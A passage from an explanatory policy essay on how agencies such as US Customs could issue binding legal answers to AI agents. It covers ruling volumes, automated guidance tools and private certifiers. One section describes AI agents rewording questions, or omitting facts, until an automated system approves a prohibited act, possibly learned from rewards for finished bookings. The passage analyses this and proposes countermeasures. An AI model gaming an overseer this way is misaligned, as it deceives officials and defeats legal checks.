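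The official who gives the answer would gain considerable power. A letter that now influences one company could change what thousands of agents do the next day, so politicians and businesses would have more reason to pressure that official. The developer would also gain influence because it would choose which questions to ask and how to describe the facts, and its smaller rivals might have to accept the result.

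O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing AI agents go to panels of federal trial judges chosen at random from around the country, so that no single judge's philosophy prevails. Agencies could adopt similar safeguards for rulings that cover many agents. The FEC's vote and public comment period, for example, make its opinions slower to obtain but harder for one official to control. If rulings expired, officials would also have to reconsider them after seeing how agents applied them.

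## Whether officials could answer questions from AI agents in volume

Votes, comment periods and expiry dates would slow each ruling, and most agencies already answer very few questions. Suppose 10,000 US companies each use one AI agent, and each agent meets one unclear prohibition a month that is worth asking about. This assumption is modest, since one agent can make thousands of bookings, but it would produce 120,000 requests a year. The table shows how long each of four procedures would take to answer them all at its usual pace.

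| Procedure | Answers a year | Time to answer 120,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department opinions on foreign bribery | About 1.5 (65 from 1980 to 2023) | About 80,000 years |
| Antitrust business review letters | About 5 | About 24,000 years |
| IRS private letter rulings | 1,436 (in 2007) | About 84 years |
| Customs rulings | About 3,990 | About 30 years |

The customs figure is an estimate of yearly requests from U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Supporting Statement Administrative Rulings* (2025) and includes about 100 appeals. The agency expects to spend 46 staff hours and almost $3,900 on each request. At that rate, 120,000 requests would cost about $465 million and occupy about 3,100 full-time staff. Questions about bribery or competition would probably take longer.

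But many agents would ask the same questions. If each answer settled 30 requests on average, officials would have to decide only 4,000 questions, about as many as the customs agency handles now.

### Customs rulings

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects duties on imports, and the rate depends on the goods' category in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule. If the device maker buys tubing for its insulin pumps from a supplier in Malaysia, it may not know whether to declare the tubing as plastic tubes or as parts of a medical instrument. It can ask CBP for a ruling before the first shipment arrives.

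eCFR's *Part 177—Administrative Rulings* lets any person or association with a "direct and demonstrable interest" in a question request a ruling, either directly or through an authorised agent. The authorised agent must be a person, so a customs broker could file the request, but an AI agent could probably only draft it.

The device maker would describe the tubing and its use and send a photograph, with a sample if possible. CBP will not rule on hypothetical questions or completed transactions. Part 177 mentions no fee. CBP estimates that a typical request takes 20 hours to prepare, a quarter of the average for the IRS's procedure.

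CBP acknowledges a complete electronic request within one business day and generally rules within 30 calendar days, according to *U.S CBP Electronic Ruling (eRuling)* (2025), a blog's copy of the agency's instructions. Rulings can take longer if CBP needs a laboratory test or has to consult another agency. Thirty days is fast for a written ruling but too slow for an agent that has to place a purchase order today.

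The ruling binds all CBP staff, and a port officer who thinks it is wrong must refer it to headquarters. The device maker must also use the ruling's classification for later shipments of the tubing or risk a penalty, so it can no longer declare the goods under a category with a lower duty and hope that nobody objects. The ruling does not fix the rate of duty, which the government can raise for a whole category, as it did repeatedly in 2025.

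U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) publishes its rulings in a searchable database. It counted 174,341 of them in October 2012, and Ray put the number above 200,000 in 2024. Importers, brokers and lawyers use the database to predict how CBP will treat similar products. A rival that imports identical tubing may cite the principle of the device maker's ruling, but under the regulation only the recipient should rely on it. A customs official told Ray that "everybody looks for lessons" in other importers' rulings anyway.

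CBP can withdraw a ruling less than 60 days old by writing to the recipient. To change an older one, it must publish a proposal in its weekly Customs Bulletin, allow 30 days for comments and then publish its decision, which ordinarily takes effect 60 days later. The device maker would have about three months' warning. According to a Federal Register notice, Congress required this procedure in the 1993 statute that implemented the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the customs service adopted detailed regulations in 2002.

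A published change also overrides rulings on substantially identical goods, even if the notice doesn't mention them. An importer with hundreds of rulings therefore has to check every notice for products like its own, which an AI agent could do well.

### Why tariff questions suit a high volume

| | Tariff classification | Foreign bribery | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | A product, its materials and its use | A payment, the people involved and the motive | An agreement and its likely effect on a market |
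| Possible answers | Categories in a published schedule | A judgment on all the circumstances | A per se violation, or a weighing of benefits and harm |
| Whether officials would examine the act anyway | Often, when the goods arrive | Only if they investigate | Only if they investigate |
| Usual cost of a mistake | Duty and sometimes a penalty | Possible prosecution | Possible prosecution and treble damages |

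A product stays the same from one shipment to the next, so a ruling on the tubing can settle hundreds of later imports. The Justice Department could approve one factory visit and still know little about the next, because the guests might have more or less influence over purchasing. An antitrust answer can become outdated even if the companies do what they promised, for instance if a competitor leaves the market.

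Answering in advance also saves CBP some work later, because its staff are responsible for classifying imports whether or not anyone has asked. The Justice Department would otherwise never look at most factory visits, so each opinion adds to its workload.

Officials answering tariff questions choose from a fixed list of classifications, and an importer can send them the object in dispute. These questions can still be hard, and CBP's reversal on imported day planners led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Mead*. A question about a sales director's motives is harder because there is no object for officials to examine.

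### One answer for many companies

Officials could save the most work by answering a common question once and letting everyone in the same situation rely on the answer. Federal Election Commission opinions already work this way. According to Ray, Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff also write interpretative letters that third parties may rely on.

Agencies can choose to answer requests that raise questions many people share. A former official of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division told Ray that about a quarter of requests led to opinion letters. Staff looked for questions specific enough to be interesting but broad enough to help employers generally, and sometimes answered the others by telephone.

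An agency could write such an answer for AI agents as a list of conditions that software can check. The Justice Department might, for example, approve factory visits where the foreign ministry chooses the guests, flights are in economy class, the hotel costs no more than $250 a night and the company pays for no leisure activities. A company whose agent confirmed each condition would get the same protection as one that had requested an opinion itself. A trip that didn't meet the conditions could still be lawful, but the company would need to request its own opinion or consult a lawyer. This design is an inference from the existing election and wage procedures, not a published proposal for bribery law.

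An official might write the list too quickly and then find it hard to change. Staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told Ray that "once you say something, it's hard to change course." AI agents could make this worse, because agents that had been booking $150 hotels might book $249 ones once they knew the limit.

Officials can reduce this risk by answering a few real requests narrowly before extending protection to everyone else. Similarly, most CBP rulings protect only the importer that asked, and headquarters can separately publish rulings likely to interest many people. The Labor Department has used its letters as examples for investigators and later as material for regulations, much as ACUS recommends. The first few companies would still wait as long as they do now, but officials would have seen several actual visits before setting a limit.

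Agents would also make mistakes in applying the conditions. If they wrongly treated 2% of 120,000 acts a year as covered by a published answer, companies would go ahead 2,400 times a year without the protection they expected. An agency could waive the penalty for an honest mistake if the agent had recorded how it checked each condition, but it should not do so for a company that left the difficult facts out of the agent's records.

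A change of administration could undo the arrangement. When the Obama administration took office, its officials decided not to send 17 letters that the Wage and Hour Division had already finished. Congress could require that companies get the kind of notice importers get before CBP changes an older ruling. This would prevent sudden reversals of existing answers, but it would not make unwilling officials issue new ones.

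### Automated official answers

Government websites already answer legal questions automatically. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) discusses the immigration service's "Emma", the Education Department's "Aidan" and the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. On the IRS site, a taxpayer chooses a topic, enters some basic information and gets an answer. Blank and Osofsky, both law professors, studied such tools from 2019 to 2023, as they explain in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025).

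Their main criticism is of "simplexity", which Cauble (2025), reviewing their book, describes as the government giving a clear and simple account of law that is really complex or ambiguous, for example by leaving out exceptions and sources of uncertainty. Such an account may be good enough for someone with an ordinary question, but an AI agent facing an unclear prohibition needs to know that it is unclear. A tool that hides this could lead the agent to conclude that it has nothing left to ask.

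Blank and Osofsky (2023) found that Emma simplified technical information, answered some questions too narrowly and left out guidance on how officials use their discretion. The tax assistant's answers sometimes matched the law and sometimes simplified it in the taxpayer's favour.

Nursing home costs show how a favourable simplification can harm someone. A taxpayer who lives in a home mainly for medical care can generally count the whole cost as a medical expense, including meals and lodging, but one who lives there for other reasons can count only the medical care. A tool that checked only whether the taxpayer lived in a nursing home, and not why, could approve far too large a deduction.

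The taxpayer would then owe the missing tax and might also face a penalty. Section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its own mistaken written advice, but only if the taxpayer asked for that advice in writing and supplied accurate information. The tax assistant carries a disclaimer that its answers are not such advice. The taxpayer could still argue that the mistake was reasonable, but could not cite an official promise.

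People with less money bear more of this risk. Blank and Osofsky (2021), in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, describe a two-tiered legal system in which well-advised taxpayers can use formal law while others depend on informal explanations. Official answers for AI agents would reproduce that division if companies with lawyers got signed rulings and everyone else got answers from a chatbot.

Programmers can also end up making legal decisions. Procedurally Taxing, a tax law blog, reports Blank and Osofsky's concern that IRS lawyers may not fully understand the choices built into the software. The two professors want agencies to oversee and review automated guidance closely, since every tool represents some official's or programmer's view of the law.

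Defenders of these tools can point to how poor the alternatives are. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a couple who read the printed instructions, phone the IRS without success and visit a crowded office before leaving $400 off their tax return. An automated answer might have saved them the trip. It is harder to decide whether the government should honor that answer.

In its 2022 recommendation on automated legal guidance, ACUS advised agencies to let users keep a dated record of the answers a tool gave them, and to consider when good-faith reliance should be a defence against a penalty. We infer that an agency could go further by making automated answers binding where its lawyers had already approved the underlying rule, and sending all other requests to a person. If software settled 90% of the 120,000 requests, the remaining 12,000 would still be three times CBP's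 present workload.

### Generative AI in government since 2025

Generative AI can answer questions that no programmer anticipated, so it is more flexible than a fixed questionnaire but harder to check in advance. The Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that generative AI uses at the agencies it examined rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In June 2025, the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an assistant called Elsa to help read and summarise documents. That November, the IRS was reported to be introducing AI agents from Salesforce in several offices, including the Office of Chief Counsel, which writes private letter rulings.

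These systems help staff and do not issue rulings, but they might still raise output considerably. If AI cut the work on a customs ruling from 46 hours to 10, the same staff could answer about 18,000 requests a year, provided officials still had time to check the drafts.

New York City let a chatbot answer businesses' questions directly. In 2024, journalists at The Markup found that it had wrongly told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he planned to shut the chatbot down. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but an agency that promised to honour every answer would still be bound by any that were wrong.

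### Rewording the question until the answer is favourable

An AI agent can easily ask an automated system the same question hundreds of times. Suppose the system mistakenly approves a prohibited act 5% of the time, independently for each wording. An agent that tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of at least one approval, and one that tries 50 has a 92% chance. In practice, answers to different wordings would tend to match, so the true figures would be lower, but the agent could also learn which facts to leave out to get approval.

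The agent might do this even if nobody told it to be dishonest. If its developer rewarded it for completing bookings, it could learn that trying again sometimes removes an obstacle.

Like the IRS, CBP makes this kind of shopping difficult. The customs rules in the eCFR require a requester to disclose any earlier customs review it knows of for the same transaction, and CBP may send its views on a withdrawn request to the port that will handle the goods.

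An automated service could apply the same principle, although this too is an inference. It would record every question under the responsible company's name, including questions from subsidiaries and outside contractors. A favourable answer would protect the company only if the company had disclosed any earlier unfavourable one. If the agent asked again without a material new fact, the service would repeat its first answer.

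The government would also learn a lot about companies' plans from those records. Some companies would stop asking, for the same reason they avoid the Justice Department now. An agency could let people ask about the law anonymously and require a name only for an answer that binds the agency. But a company could then test its wording anonymously and submit the version that worked, so the agency would need to check binding requests separately, with people reviewing a sample.

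A fee would discourage repeated questions and help pay for staff, but a fee high enough to deter a large company would shut out a small one. Allowing free requests up to a yearly limit, with higher charges after that, would be fairer. The limit would have to apply to each company rather than each agent, because a company can start another thousand agents in minutes.

### Answers from private bodies

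A legislature can also let approved private organisations check companies, and can give the results legal effect. Congress did this in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which restricts how websites collect personal information from children. An industry group or another organisation can submit guidelines to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which invites public comment and must decide within 180 days whether to approve them. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's privacy rule.

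Under this "safe harbour", private programmes do the routine work of reviewing websites and answering members' questions, and the FTC reviews the programmes. Member companies are protected only if they follow the guidelines.

A California bill, SB 813, proposed something similar for AI in 2025. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would have helped developers defend against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. In 2023, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the results those regulators had to achieve.

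None of these arrangements was designed to tell an AI agent whether a particular act is lawful. Judging from the children's privacy programme, a private body could certify that a travel agent's software applied bribery conditions that the Justice Department had approved, and could test the software after each update, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau struggled to do for Upstart's lending model. But officials would still have to write or approve the conditions, because a private body could not settle what the bribery statute means.

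The main objection is that companies choose and pay their certifier, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A developer could also try different certifiers until one approved its agent, much as an agent might reword a question. In 2021 the FTC removed the company Aristotle from its list of children's privacy programmes after raising concerns about how well it monitored its members. The FTC was able to detect the problem and act on it, but Aristotle may have checked some members poorly for years.

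Changing who pays does not remove the conflict of interest. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI and human reviewers to assess certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. The companies' pay depends partly on how much spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse approval. A government could instead assign certifiers at random, pay them a fixed fee and recheck a sample of their decisions. Developers would then have less reason to prefer a lenient certifier, but they could no longer choose a quick or knowledgeable one.

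How much protection a certificate gives also depends on who can sue. Only public authorities enforce the children's privacy statute, so a safe harbour that binds them removes most of the legal risk under that law. Courts have refused to let private plaintiffs sue under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, so Congress could protect the device maker from most claims under that Act by creating a safe harbour that binds both the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In antitrust, customers and competitors can sue too, so Congress would also have to limit their claims. They would have good reason to object if a private body paid by the defendant had approved the agreement that harmed them.
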